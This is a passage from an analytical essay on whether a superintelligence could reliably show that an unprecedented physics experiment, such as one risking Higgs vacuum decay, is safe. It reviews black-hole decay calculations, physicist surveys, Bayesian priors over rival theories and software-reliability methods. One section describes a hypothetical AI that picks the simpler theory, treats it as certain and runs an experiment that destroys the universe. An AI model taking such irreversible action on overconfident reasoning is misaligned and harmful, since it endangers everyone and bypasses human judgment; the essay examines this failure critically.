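Critics objected to the method. Rossi (2025), in *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse*, explains that it was designed for a field in a heat bath, so it treats the hole's surroundings as if they were as hot as the hole. A real hole that small would usually be much hotter than the space around it. In 2021 Shkerin and Sibiryakov studied the effect of this temperature difference in a simplified model with only one dimension of space. *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath* (Hu, Kamada and Shkerin, 2026) reports their finding that decay near a hole in empty space can remain exponentially unlikely however hot the hole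 is. In 2022 Strumia argued that black holes do not make the Higgs vacuum decay quickly.

Between December 2025 and August 2026, several groups published more detailed calculations. Rossi followed a thin-walled bubble around a black hole formed by a collapsing star. He found that the black hole lowers the exponent B by at most 13%, and that the effect disappears for the smallest black holes. If B were 1,000, a 13% reduction would make decay about 10⁵⁶ times faster, but the probability would still be only about 10⁻³⁷⁸.

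Hu and colleagues returned to one dimension of space and put the black hole in a bath of radiation at a different temperature from the hole's. With the bath's temperature held fixed, heating the hole never made decay likely. They point out that their model leaves out the change in the hole's entropy, which is important to the original claim. The model also leaves out the way radiation thins as it spreads through three dimensions, which should make decay rarer.

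Geller and Telem found that a hot black hole produces fast-moving bubbles, as the original claim suggests, but the bubbles quickly radiate away much of their energy. For black holes of some sizes, decay is still exponentially faster than in empty space, though it is never likely. Their calculation covers thin-walled bubbles in two simple models.

Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov (2026), in *False vacuum decay around black holes*, did not assume a thin bubble wall and solved the equations numerically in three spatial dimensions. For a simple potential, the lowest value of B with a black hole was 48, compared with 91 without one, in units set by the strength of the field's self-interaction. They estimate that B is between 52 and 65 for the smallest holes. A hole's radiation weakens as it spreads, so even a very hot hole does not easily create a bubble large enough to grow. They conclude that black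 holes most likely do not trigger decay of the Higgs vacuum.

Researchers are converging on the view that a realistic black hole does not make vacuum decay likely, but they have not agreed on why or on how large the effect is. Rossi holds that heat does not drive the decay, whereas Geller and Telem start with bubbles that the hole's heat produces. The tiniest holes have practically no effect in Rossi's calculation or in Geller and Telem's, but in the numerical calculation even these holes lower B by 29% to 43%. The results may differ because the calculations use different potentials and bubble walls.

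The results are also not fully independent. Geller and Telem worked with Rossi on an earlier version of their paper. Gazizov and colleagues used a method from Shkerin and Sibiryakov, and Shkerin also worked on the heat-bath calculation.

The three-dimensional calculations all considered only spherical bubbles centred on the black hole, an assumption that has already failed in a related case. In *Thermal false vacuum decay near black holes is aspherical*, Gorbunov, Levkov and Maslov (2026) studied a hole in equilibrium with its surroundings and found that, unless the hole is very small, the most likely bubble forms on one side of it. A calculation that leaves out the more likely bubble will underestimate how often decay happens. This probably doesn't make the original claim correct, because the spherical bubble is still the most likely one near the smallest holes, where the danger was supposed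 to be greatest. But Gorbunov and colleagues expect lopsided bubbles in every kind of decay near black holes, and nobody has yet checked how much they matter for a hole in empty space.

None of the recent calculations combines the actual Higgs potential, bubbles of any shape and the bubble's effect on the black hole. *Destroying the universe* gives an 80% probability that decay remains exponentially unlikely near tiny black holes. It cites Geller and Telem but not the later numerical result, which is a reason to put the probability somewhat higher.

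Rossi recounts that William Hiscock proposed a solution in 1987, and that Peter Arnold argued against it in 1990 because its energy did not match the black hole's temperature. Rossi now finds that Hiscock's solution is correct for a black hole formed by collapse. If Rossi is right, the answer was in print for 38 years while other theorists developed a claim that contradicted it.

The experts in the dispute all accepted the same basic laws but disagreed about which starting conditions and approximations were right, which Ord and colleagues would call questions of model and calculation. For about a decade, the experts could not agree whether the chance of decay near a small black hole was close to 1 or hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller. A safety argument from 2016 that relied on either side would have had a large chance of being wrong. A superintelligence could shorten such a dispute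 by doing the whole calculation and having a proof checker verify the mathematics, but it would still need to choose the right starting conditions.

### What physicists believe

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 researchers for their opinions and received 20 replies, 17 of them from people who had published work on vacuum decay. The 20 respondents gave an average probability of 45.6% that the vacuum is metastable, but their answers varied widely. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, six answered 50%, and seven answered 10% or less.

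Most of their explanations began with the same two beliefs, that the Standard Model predicts metastability and that it is probably wrong at very high energies. Those who gave high answers trusted the prediction anyway. Those who chose 50% mostly thought nobody could know, and most who gave low answers expected new physics to make the vacuum stable. The low answers are hard to justify from these beliefs alone, because unknown physics could also make the vacuum less stable.

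Stone and colleagues then asked how likely it was, if the vacuum is metastable, that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it decay. Eleven respondents answered 0%, five answered between 90% and 100%, one answered 50% and one answered 10%. The reported average of 18.8% cannot be right if all 20 answered, because the average would be at least 25.5% even if the two answers not described were both 0%.

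Four of those who answered 0% argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would already have happened, either in the hot early universe or in some natural event since. Strumia's work weakens this argument. Heat strengthens the barrier, and cosmic rays never collide a thousand at a time, so neither the early universe nor cosmic-ray collisions test what a thousand Higgs bosons moving in step would do. Respondents at the other extreme argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. This argument is also weak, because the laws might allow the critical state to exist but provide no practical way to produce it.

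The survey is a better guide to the arguments than to the probabilities. Stone and colleagues do not claim that it represents physicists in general. Some researchers declined to take part because they feared the media would use the results to suggest that present colliders are dangerous. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear may have led some respondents to lower their answers without realizing it.

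*Destroying the universe* breaks the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger Higgs vacuum decay into smaller estimates. Its author gives a 90% chance that the measured values imply metastability and an 80% chance that the Standard Model's prediction survives at high energies, or about 70% for both. If the Higgs vacuum is metastable, the essay gives a 10% chance that such a civilization could create the thousand-boson state and a 20% chance that small black holes trigger decay. If they do, there is a 30% chance that the civilization could make them. With existing methods, accelerating a muon to the energy required would take a machine almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Together these probabilities give about 11%, which the essay rounds to 10%.

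The author adds 16% for instabilities unrelated to the Standard Model's Higgs potential. A theory of quantum gravity may allow many different states of empty space. In string theory, a leading candidate, almost all of them appear to be metastable. The author gives an 80% chance that ours is metastable in this way and, if so, a 20% chance that someone could trigger its decay, but calls the second figure a guess. The total is about 25%, nearly two-thirds of it from physics that nobody can yet calculate.

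### Which questions calculation could settle

These figures also roughly indicate how much better theory could achieve. If a superintelligence proved that, under the Standard Model, no machine could create the thousand-boson state and no black hole could trigger decay, the author's estimate would fall from 25% to 16%. If it instead found a workable design for such a machine, the estimate would rise to about 75%, because the only remaining condition would be that the Higgs vacuum is metastable. Either result would be valuable, but no calculation within the Standard Model could remove the 16%.

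Questions that calculation could answer from accepted laws:

- Would Strumia's electron beams still trigger decay if the computation included scattering and heat?
- Can any arrangement of beams produce a converging wave of about a thousand Higgs bosons?
- How unlikely is decay in a two-particle collision if the bubble can have any shape?
- Does a small black hole trigger decay with the actual Higgs potential and lopsided bubbles?

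Questions that need measurement:

- What are the exact mass of the top quark and strength of the strong force? These decide whether the Standard Model predicts metastability, and how much energy a trigger would need.
- Did small black holes form in the early universe? Astronomers have not confirmed any that are now evaporating. If they found one, it would be strong evidence that such holes do not trigger decay.
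- How much less energy does the lower state have? Strumia suggests that collisions of a few particles at extremely high energies could reveal this without creating a bubble.

Questions about laws beyond the Standard Model:

- Do undiscovered particles change the Higgs potential below 10¹⁰ GeV?
- Does quantum gravity allow other states with less energy than ours, and what would trigger a change to one of them?
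- What happens when two particles collide with enough energy for quantum gravity to matter?

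## Whether undiscovered physics sets a lower limit on the risk

An undiscovered law of physics might make an experiment fatal. If nothing like the experiment happens in nature, no past event has tested for such a law. The strongest argument that the error term has a lower limit starts from this possibility and requires only Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives.

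### Two theories that agree on everything so far

Let S be an accepted theory under which a proposed experiment is harmless, and D a rival under which it is fatal. Suppose that D gives every observation anyone has made exactly the same probability as S does, so that the two differ only about the proposed experiment. If E stands for all the evidence, Bayes' theorem says that

P(D|E) / P(S|E) = [P(D) / P(S)] × [P(E|D) / P(E|S)]

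The left-hand side is the odds of D against S given the evidence. P(D)/P(S) is the prior odds, and the last fraction compares how well the two theories predicted the evidence. They predicted it equally well, so this fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If D was a million times less probable than S before anyone collected evidence, it is still a million times less probable after centuries of experiments.

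The formula does not include the reasoner's intelligence. A superintelligence could derive both theories' predictions perfectly, in ten different ways, and check them with a proof checker, but it would only confirm that the predictions are equal. A proof that the experiment is harmless under S doesn't help either, because D can be true even if the proof is valid. Since D implies disaster, the real risk is at least P(D|E). The argument therefore sets a lower limit on the error term as well as on the chance of a flaw.

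Only an observation that the two theories predict differently could change the odds. The experiment's result is the only such observation, and if D is true, nobody will survive to use it.

Reasoning can still rule out a rival theory that contradicts itself. A superintelligence might show that relativity and quantum mechanics together allow very few consistent theories, and that D is not one of them. Giddings and Mangano used a weaker argument of this kind when they noted that in no known consistent theory is a black hole stable and also able to lose its charge.

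Real rivals also seldom differ from the accepted theory in only one place. A new particle that changed the outcome of the experiment would usually change other things slightly. If D predicts 1% more events of some kind than S, counting N events will on average favour the true theory by a factor of about

e^(Nδ²/2)

where δ is the fractional difference, in this case 0.01. About 140,000 events would give a factor of 1,000. If the difference were one part in a billion, the same factor would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ events. The floor is therefore absolute only for theories that agree exactly. For the others, it depends on how small a difference the ruler can measure.

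### The price of an extra rule

A theory like D always exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the philosopher André Kukla's method for constructing one, which is to take any theory and say that the world obeys it when somebody is looking and behaves differently when nobody is. Anyone can likewise write down "the accepted laws, except that this machine destroys the Earth". The lower limit on the risk depends on how probable such theories were to begin with.

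One common answer is a simplicity prior, which assigns lower probability to theories that take more information to state. If D takes k more bits (yes-or-no choices) to state than S, the prior odds of D relative to S are about 2⁻ᵏ.

| Extra bits | Prior odds of the dangerous theory | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 8 million |
| 30 | 10⁻⁹ | 7 |
| 50 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000007 |
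| 100 | 10⁻³⁰ | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |

Thirty bits is very little, since computers normally use 32 to store four letters of text. An exception that picked out one machine and described what it did to the Earth would probably take well over a hundred bits. On this prior, the risk from any one arbitrary exception is negligible.

But a dangerous theory can take far fewer bits to specify than that. If two theories differ only in the value of a constant, D only has to specify that the value lies in the dangerous range. If a tenth of the plausible values are dangerous, this takes just over three bits. The dangerous theory can even be the simpler one. Given the best current measurements, the Standard Model by itself predicts that empty space is metastable. A theory that adds a particle to make empty space stable needs extra bits to describe that particle. Many of the physicists Stone and colleagues surveyed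 expect the Standard Model to fail at high energies anyway, so they evidently don't rank theories by length alone.

The number of bits also depends on the programming language, and physics does not determine which language to use. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing can differ in length by up to about the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That program can easily exceed 100 bits. A theory that needs 100 extra bits in one language might therefore need only 30 in another, which would make it 10²¹ times more probable.

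Small probabilities can also add up, because there are many long theories. As many as 2ᵏ theories take k extra bits, and each has prior odds of 2⁻ᵏ. If, at every length, one in a million of the theories that fit the evidence is dangerous, the dangerous ones have a combined probability of about one in a million. The table therefore gives an upper limit on the risk from a single named theory, but not on the risk from all dangerous theories together.

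The prior itself is hard to justify. There are infinitely many possible theories and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so nearly all of the long ones must be very improbable. But this doesn't determine how fast the probabilities fall as theories get longer, or show that any particular long theory is improbable. Physicists have also done well by preferring simple laws, but that record comes from cases where somebody could test the law, and even a few hundred successes could not justify odds of 10³⁰ to 1.

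The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more specific argument by Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. Two theories that predict the same observations may still differ in how well the evidence supports them, because one may follow from a more general theory with its own support. Physicists have strong evidence that the same field equations apply everywhere, so an exception for one machine would be complicated and would also go against that evidence. This is a good reason to ignore arbitrary exceptions, but it doesn't count against vacuum decay, which follows from the general equations.

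### An AI that prefers the simpler theory

*What qualities does an AGI need to have to realize the risk*, a question posted on LessWrong, imagines a universe where vacuum decay can be triggered but an advanced AI does not know this. The AI follows Occam's razor, preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the facts. It settles on a theory that agrees with everything observable but rules out vacuum decay, and then runs an experiment that destroys the universe. The person asking could not see how to prevent this without forcing the AI to reject every theory in which vacuum decay is impossible.

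One argument is that an AI that knew enough to run such an experiment would probably know about the danger. One objection is that a theory simpler than the true one might explain colliders, black holes and supernovae correctly, and fail only in unnatural conditions that the AI created. The first argument is fairly convincing for the Higgs field, because bringing a thousand Higgs bosons together would require understanding that field very well. It is less convincing for an undiscovered field, which an experiment might disturb by accident.

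The AI goes wrong because it uses Occam's razor to pick one theory and then acts as if that theory were certain. It could instead use simplicity to assign probabilities and keep both theories in its calculations. If the simpler theory were 1,000 times as probable, the experiment would still have a risk of about 1 in 1,000, or eight million expected deaths. The AI could refuse to run the experiment while still believing the simpler theory, so nobody would need to force it to believe the more complicated one. But this works only if the AI has thought of the more complicated theory or has assigned some probability to theories it hasn't thought of.

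### Theories nobody has thought of

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times the upper end of Lord Kelvin's final estimate. Ord and colleagues attribute his error to ignorance of radioactive heat. They also mention that biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years. A more careful observer could have corrected the count at any time by looking again at the same kind of evidence, but rechecking Kelvin's reasoning would not have revealed radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896 when uranium salts darkened his photographic plates. At most, a superintelligence in Kelvin's place could have allowed for an unknown source of heat, without knowing how strong it was.

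Philosophers have long worried that theories nobody has imagined might also fit the evidence. John Stuart Mill thought there were probably a thousand such theories that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Pierre Duhem gave the example of light, which physicists had taken to be either a stream of particles or a wave. An experiment that ruled out one of these would prove the other only if light could not be anything else.

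In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that today's best theories probably have "unconceived alternatives", theories that the evidence also supports but nobody has thought of yet. In mechanics, Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then the modern one. Stanford argues that at each stage the available evidence also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived. He finds the same pattern in many other fields.

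A safety argument needs the accepted theory to be right about the experiment, which it can be even if another theory later replaces it. At 300 metres a second, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about one part in two trillion. At 90% of the speed of light, it gives less than half the true value. The theory that replaced Newton's kept the predictions people had tested and changed those for conditions nobody had reached. Stanford's history is therefore only a weak reason to distrust a theory's prediction about a familiar experiment, but a much stronger reason to distrust its prediction about an unprecedented one.

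Statisticians represent theories no one has thought of with a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories under consideration is true. The catch-all adds τ × r to the risk, where τ is the probability that the catch-all is true and r is the probability that the experiment is fatal if it is. If τ is one in ten and r is one in a million, the catch-all adds a risk of one in ten million.

Evidence cannot settle the value of τ in the usual way, because Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else is true" doesn't predict anything definite. The statisticians George Barnard and Dennis Lindley argued about this in a discussion excerpted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Barnard said that calculating probabilities for data requires very well-defined hypotheses. Lindley replied that the probabilities apply only among the hypotheses suggested so far,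 and that he would add a brilliant new one if it came along. Maurice Bartlett objected that this was inconsistent. Leaving a theory out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a formal way to add new theories. They give the catch-all a positive probability without specifying its size. A new theory takes its probability from the catch-all's share, and the odds among the older theories do not change. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella and all five test positive. She has considered a clean kitchen, where 1% of dishes are infected, and a dirty one, where 20% are. The results favour the dirty kitchen by about three million to one. But five positives would be very surprising even there, so she considers another possibility, that her test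 strips are contaminated. If all three hypotheses had equal priors, contamination is now about 3,000 times as probable as the dirty kitchen.

The inspector had a warning that her list was incomplete, because neither hypothesis on it predicted the results well. S already predicts all the evidence well, so a reasoner comparing S with D would not get this warning.

Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme also gives only the odds between theories on the list. A ruler could learn from it that S is a billion times as probable as each known rival, but not how probable S is, so it would have no figure for the error term. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another problem. Normally, if Bayesian reasoners are considering the true hypothesis, their predictions are guaranteed to converge on its predictions given enough evidence. The scheme loses this guarantee because people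 could keep proposing false theories tailored to the data they already have. The paper restores the guarantee by giving new theories no credit for old data. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, so it is of little use to a ruler that may not survive its first mistake.

### What effective field theory protects

Modern physicists have an answer to these historical arguments that Kelvin and Newton lacked. An effective field theory describes particles and forces up to some energy, and represents the influence of anything heavier as small corrections. If undiscovered particles appear at an energy Λ, their effect on a process at a lower energy E is typically about (E/Λ)². In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that each such theory specifies the range in which it applies, and that once experimenters have tested it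 in part of that range, they can be confident that it will work in the rest. Newton's theory of gravity gave no indication of where it would fail.

Carroll applies this to the Core Theory, the combination of the Standard Model and Einstein's theory of gravity. Experimenters have tested it up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. Chemical reactions involve roughly 10 electronvolts, so particles that appear only above the tested range should alter them by no more than about (10/10¹¹)², or one part in 10²⁰. Carroll doesn't claim this is a proof, because it assumes that the framework of quantum field theory is right. But it is a strong reason to think that no undiscovered heavy particle will noticeably change chemistry or make it dangerous to drop a pencil.

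The protection is weakest for unprecedented experiments. In Strumia's hypothetical machine, each Higgs boson carries about 10⁹ GeV, ten million times the tested energy. If new particles appeared at 10⁴ GeV, the formula would give a correction of 10¹⁰, which means only that the approximation has broken down. The machine could instead use about 10²¹ bosons of 1,000 GeV, much nearer the tested range, but together they would form a very strong field, which Carroll's argument does not cover either.

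Effective field theory even strengthens the case for a lower limit, because the suppression that protects ordinary physics from unknown heavy particles also makes them hard to detect. A new particle at 10⁹ GeV could determine whether the Higgs vacuum is stable, because the barrier between the two states lies at about 10¹⁰ GeV. But its effect on collisions at 100 GeV would be about (10²/10⁹)², or one part in 10¹⁴. Favouring the true theory by a factor of 1,000 would take about 10²⁹ events by the counting formula above, while the LHC's planned programme had about 10¹⁷ collisions in each main detector.

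Some observations can avoid this problem. The Standard Model predicts that protons practically never decay, so even one clear case would be strong evidence of new physics at energies far above those of any collider. A superintelligence could look for other effects where known physics predicts practically no signal, but a dangerous theory need not produce one.

### What a failed search can prove

Many philosophers are unwilling to doubt a good theory merely because a rival might exist. Philip Kitcher responded to this worry, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". A superintelligence could search for rivals far more thoroughly than people can, and if it found none, that would be evidence that none exist.

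*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves a version of this claim. If a theory has few alternatives, scientists are less likely to find one, and the theory is more likely to be right. A failed search is therefore evidence that few alternatives exist, and so evidence for the theory. The proof assumes that the number of alternatives might be finite and is unrelated to how hard they are to find. Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism from the 1980s onwards, long before the LHC found the particle.

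Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, gives a formula for the strength of this evidence. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a theory has no equally well-supported rival, and s the probability that the search would find such a rival if there were one. If the search finds nothing, then

P(no rival) = 1 / [1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)]

With p at 0.2 and s at 0.9, the result is about 0.71, so a search that finds no rival lowers the chance that one exists from 80% to about 29%. To lower it from 80% to one in a million, the search could miss at most about one rival in four million.

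Dellsén argues that a search is more likely to succeed if the searchers are numerous, skilled and open to new ideas, and have plenty of time. A superintelligence might have all these advantages. But he adds that rivals are harder to find in some fields, and that subatomic physics and cosmology may be among them because their concepts are remote from everyday ones. A superintelligence might not share this human difficulty, but it could have blind spots of its own. If 1% of rivals needed a concept it could not form, s could never exceed 0.99, even if copies with the same blind spot joined the search. In this example, the chance of an undiscovered rival would then never fall below about 4%.

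Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a search for alternatives may also fail because the problem is too hard for the people working on it. The failure may be even stronger evidence for this than for the theory. They suggest looking at the field's record, since repeated successful predictions are a sign that its theories have few serious competitors. Tushar Menon later objected that the argument is significant only if people choose implausible prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid replied that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. That answer is reasonable for collider physics at tested energies, but much less reassuring for conditions that nobody has produced, where there is no record of success.

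The argument also depends on what counts as an alternative. Dawid and colleagues count two versions of a theory as the same if they differ only in the value of a parameter. They treat the simple Higgs model, for example, as one theory whatever the mass of the Higgs boson. This makes sense if the question is whether the Higgs boson exists. But whether the vacuum is metastable depends on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, so physicists could find no alternative theories and still be unable to rule out the danger.

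### Listing the rivals

A superintelligence might try to remove its blind spots by going through possible theories mechanically. The thought experiment *That Alien Message* describes a civilisation doing something similar with a message that arrives bit by bit. People look for simple equations and other rules that would predict the next part, and physicists invent new theories of physics for universes that might have produced it.

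For real physics, a reasoner could start with the shortest additions to the accepted theory and work upwards. There are about a billion additions of 30 bits, a manageable number. There are about 10³⁰ of 100 bits, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ every second would need 40,000 years to get through them all. A clever reasoner could skip many of them, but deriving a prediction from some theories might take an unlimited time.

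The value of the list would depend on how much probability remained in the longer theories, which again depends on the prior. Suppose the search covered everything up to 100 bits. If all the additions of length k had a combined probability of 2⁻ᵏ, those longer than 100 bits would account for only about 10⁻³⁰. If the combined probability for each length were instead 1/[k(k + 1)], which also adds up to 1 over all lengths, they would account for about 1%. The observations don't favour either prior over the other.

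Putting a theory on the list doesn't refute it either. If the search finds D, the odds of D against S are still the prior odds. The search helps mainly by showing where the theories disagree, so that the ruler can look for safe observations to decide between them. Engineers could also redesign the experiment to be harmless under every theory on the list.

A superintelligence could therefore lower the floor by gathering evidence and finding contradictions in rival theories. But it could not show by reasoning alone that the floor lies below a given value, because that depends on a prior that the evidence does not fix. For arbitrary exceptions to well-tested laws, any sensible prior makes the floor low enough to ignore. But for an experiment that goes beyond the range of present theories and might set off a known mechanism of disaster, none of these arguments justifies a figure near Kent's limit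 of 10⁻¹⁵.

### Stepping up slowly

If only new conditions can provide the evidence that matters, a cautious ruler might approach them in small steps and stop at any sign of trouble.

Raising the energy in small steps doesn't by itself reduce the risk if the danger has a sharp threshold and gives no warning. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that disaster begins somewhere between the highest energy anyone has tested and a target a million times higher, and the threshold is equally likely to lie in each successive 1% increase. Reaching the target takes about 1,400 such steps, each with a risk of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The total risk is still one in a million, the same as for a single jump. Small steps help only if the ruler learns something on the way or finds that a lower energy is enough for its purpose.

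Warnings can greatly reduce the total risk. If 99% of the dangerous possibilities would produce a recognizable sign before the threshold, and the ruler always stopped when it saw one, the risk would fall to one in 100 million. The remaining 1% would give no recognizable sign, however small the steps.

Even a sharp threshold can give ample warning, as it does in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces m new ones on average, a single starting neutron leads to an average total of 1/(1 − m). The total is 10 neutrons when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99, and it has no limit when m reaches 1. Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942. They could predict when the chain reaction would sustain itself because they knew what to count and had a theory that related the count to the threshold.

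Ord and colleagues recommend a similar test for estimates of risk. If a theory predicts small disasters as well as large ones, people can check whether the small ones happen as often as predicted. The test might work for strangelets, because a collider could produce short-lived ones before it produced a stable one. It is less promising for vacuum decay, which has no small version.

A bubble just below the critical size should last slightly longer before it collapses. But each tenfold reduction in its distance from that size would add only about twice the time that light takes to cross the bubble. For the Higgs field, that is around 10⁻³² seconds, far too short to measure. Experimenters would see only the particles left by the collapse. They would need a theory of the field to work out from these particles how close the bubble had come to growing, but that theory is in doubt.

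A better use of small steps would be to measure the quantities that set the threshold, while staying well below it. Strumia's proposed few-particle collisions, for example, might reveal the energy of the lower state. The ruler could then calculate the threshold and choose how far below it to stay. In Strumia's simulation of electron beams, a strength of 90 was harmless and a strength of 100 was fatal, so an error of little more than 10% in the calculation could cause a disaster. Even a wide margin would protect only against the danger from the Higgs field. An undiscovered field could have a lower threshold, and measurements of the Higgs field might not reveal it.

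## How a superintelligence could know its own error rate

A superintelligence that is wrong only once in a billion safety arguments would still need evidence to justify claiming so low an error rate, and a short record without mistakes provides very little. A reasoner that is wrong once in 10,000 arguments has a 90% chance of making no mistakes in 1,000, so a perfect record of that length hardly helps to distinguish it from one that is wrong once in a billion.

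### What a clean record supports

Suppose a reasoner has the same chance p of being wrong on each of n independent trials. Its chance of making no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If it gets every trial right, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, because a reasoner with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Lowering that upper limit to one in a billion takes three billion trials without a mistake, and lowering it to Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ takes 3 × 10¹⁵. A single mistake in n trials raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n.

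Engineers ran into this problem with safety-critical software. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a program was that reliable. Suppose an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

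t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running as long again without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to test the program for a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but then nearly all the confidence comes from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but she can test it for only a thousand. She would need to have almost that much confidence in the system before she started testing.

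They apply similar reasoning to a method of building software that has succeeded every time in n uses. If nothing else is known about the method's reliability, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a superintelligence whose first 1,000 safety arguments had all proved sound should expect about a 1-in-1,000 chance of error in the next.

Correcting each mistake as it appears helps less and less, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first and the ones that remain are rare and hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a military-style command and control program in which engineers fixed each fault they found. After 40 failures, the expected time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time so far, and after 130 failures it was 1/70. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in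 roughly 5,000 years of running.

Faster computers have since made very long tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers could show. They pointed out that once tests are easy to run, other doubts become more important, such as whether the testers have correct answers to check the program's results against. A superintelligence could answer three billion questions quickly, but somebody would have to know the correct answers to measure its error rate.

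### Whether solved problems are relevant trials

Problems with known answers mostly concern conditions physicists already understand, while the safety argument for an unprecedented experiment concerns conditions nobody has observed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that predicting a new product's reliability from older ones can go wrong because the older products are an unrepresentative sample or because the new one differs from them in some important way. They knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs or two problems are.

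Suppose a superintelligence has answered enough solved problems to support an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the new problem is different in kind, and that the superintelligence would get such a problem wrong 1 time in 1,000. Its overall chance of error is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the tested rate. To bring it down to even twice that rate, the superintelligence would have to be 99.9999% sure that the tests were relevant.

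Solved problems test for some kinds of mistake better than others. They are good tests of calculation, because the rules of algebra are the same at any energy. They are weaker tests of modelling, and they barely test for missing laws, because the people who wrote the answers used the same laws as the superintelligence.

A better test would use past upheavals in physics. For example, researchers could train a reasoner only on what physicists knew in 1890 and see whether it trusted Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. But there have been perhaps a few dozen such upheavals, and 30 correct answers out of 30 would show only that the reasoner's error rate is probably below about 10%.

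A superintelligence could create many more tests by simulating universes with invented laws. It would show a copy of itself part of the evidence from each universe and count how often the copy wrongly declared an experiment safe. This would at least measure the relevant kind of mistake. But the superintelligence could include only laws it could think of, and the measured error rate would depend on how often it included dangerous ones. That choice amounts to a prior over theories, which evidence from the real universe does not determine.

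The superintelligence could also check whether its stated confidence is accurate. A few thousand answers are enough to show whether it is wrong about once in a thousand when it claims to be 99.9% sure. It would be risky to assume that it is equally accurate when it claims an error rate of one in a billion, since physicists' stated uncertainties in Bailey's data were least reliable for rare, large errors.

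### Confidence in an argument

Since engineers cannot test software for 100,000 years, they often argue that it has no faults at all. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to validate a theory of this practice, which starts from confidence that a program is free of faults and derives a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked on combining such confidence with evidence about failure rates. If c is the chance that the program has no faults, and p is its chance of failing on each run if it has some, then its chance of surviving n runs is

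c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

This probability never falls below c, however many times the program runs. An engineer who is 99% sure that a program has no faults can therefore be at least 99% sure that it will never fail. No practical test could give her nearly that much confidence.

A doomsday experiment needs much more than 99% confidence that its safety argument has no flaw. If a flaw had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to disaster, an error term of one in a billion would require the ruler to be 99.9999% sure that there was none. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, look for evidence of perfection in the operating record of earlier, similar systems. An unprecedented experiment again raises the question of what counts as similar.

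Another way to justify high confidence in a conclusion is to calculate it from the confidence in each step of the argument. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) does this for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that connect evidence about a system to a claim such as "this system is safe". It treats confidence as a subjective probability and defines doubt as 1 minus confidence. If a conclusion depends on every step, a cautious assessor can add up the doubts. Thirty steps with a doubt of 10⁻⁹ each could leave a total doubt of 3 × 10⁻⁸.

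If independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion, an assessor can multiply the doubts instead. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the two lines of evidence are different enough to combine this way, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone.

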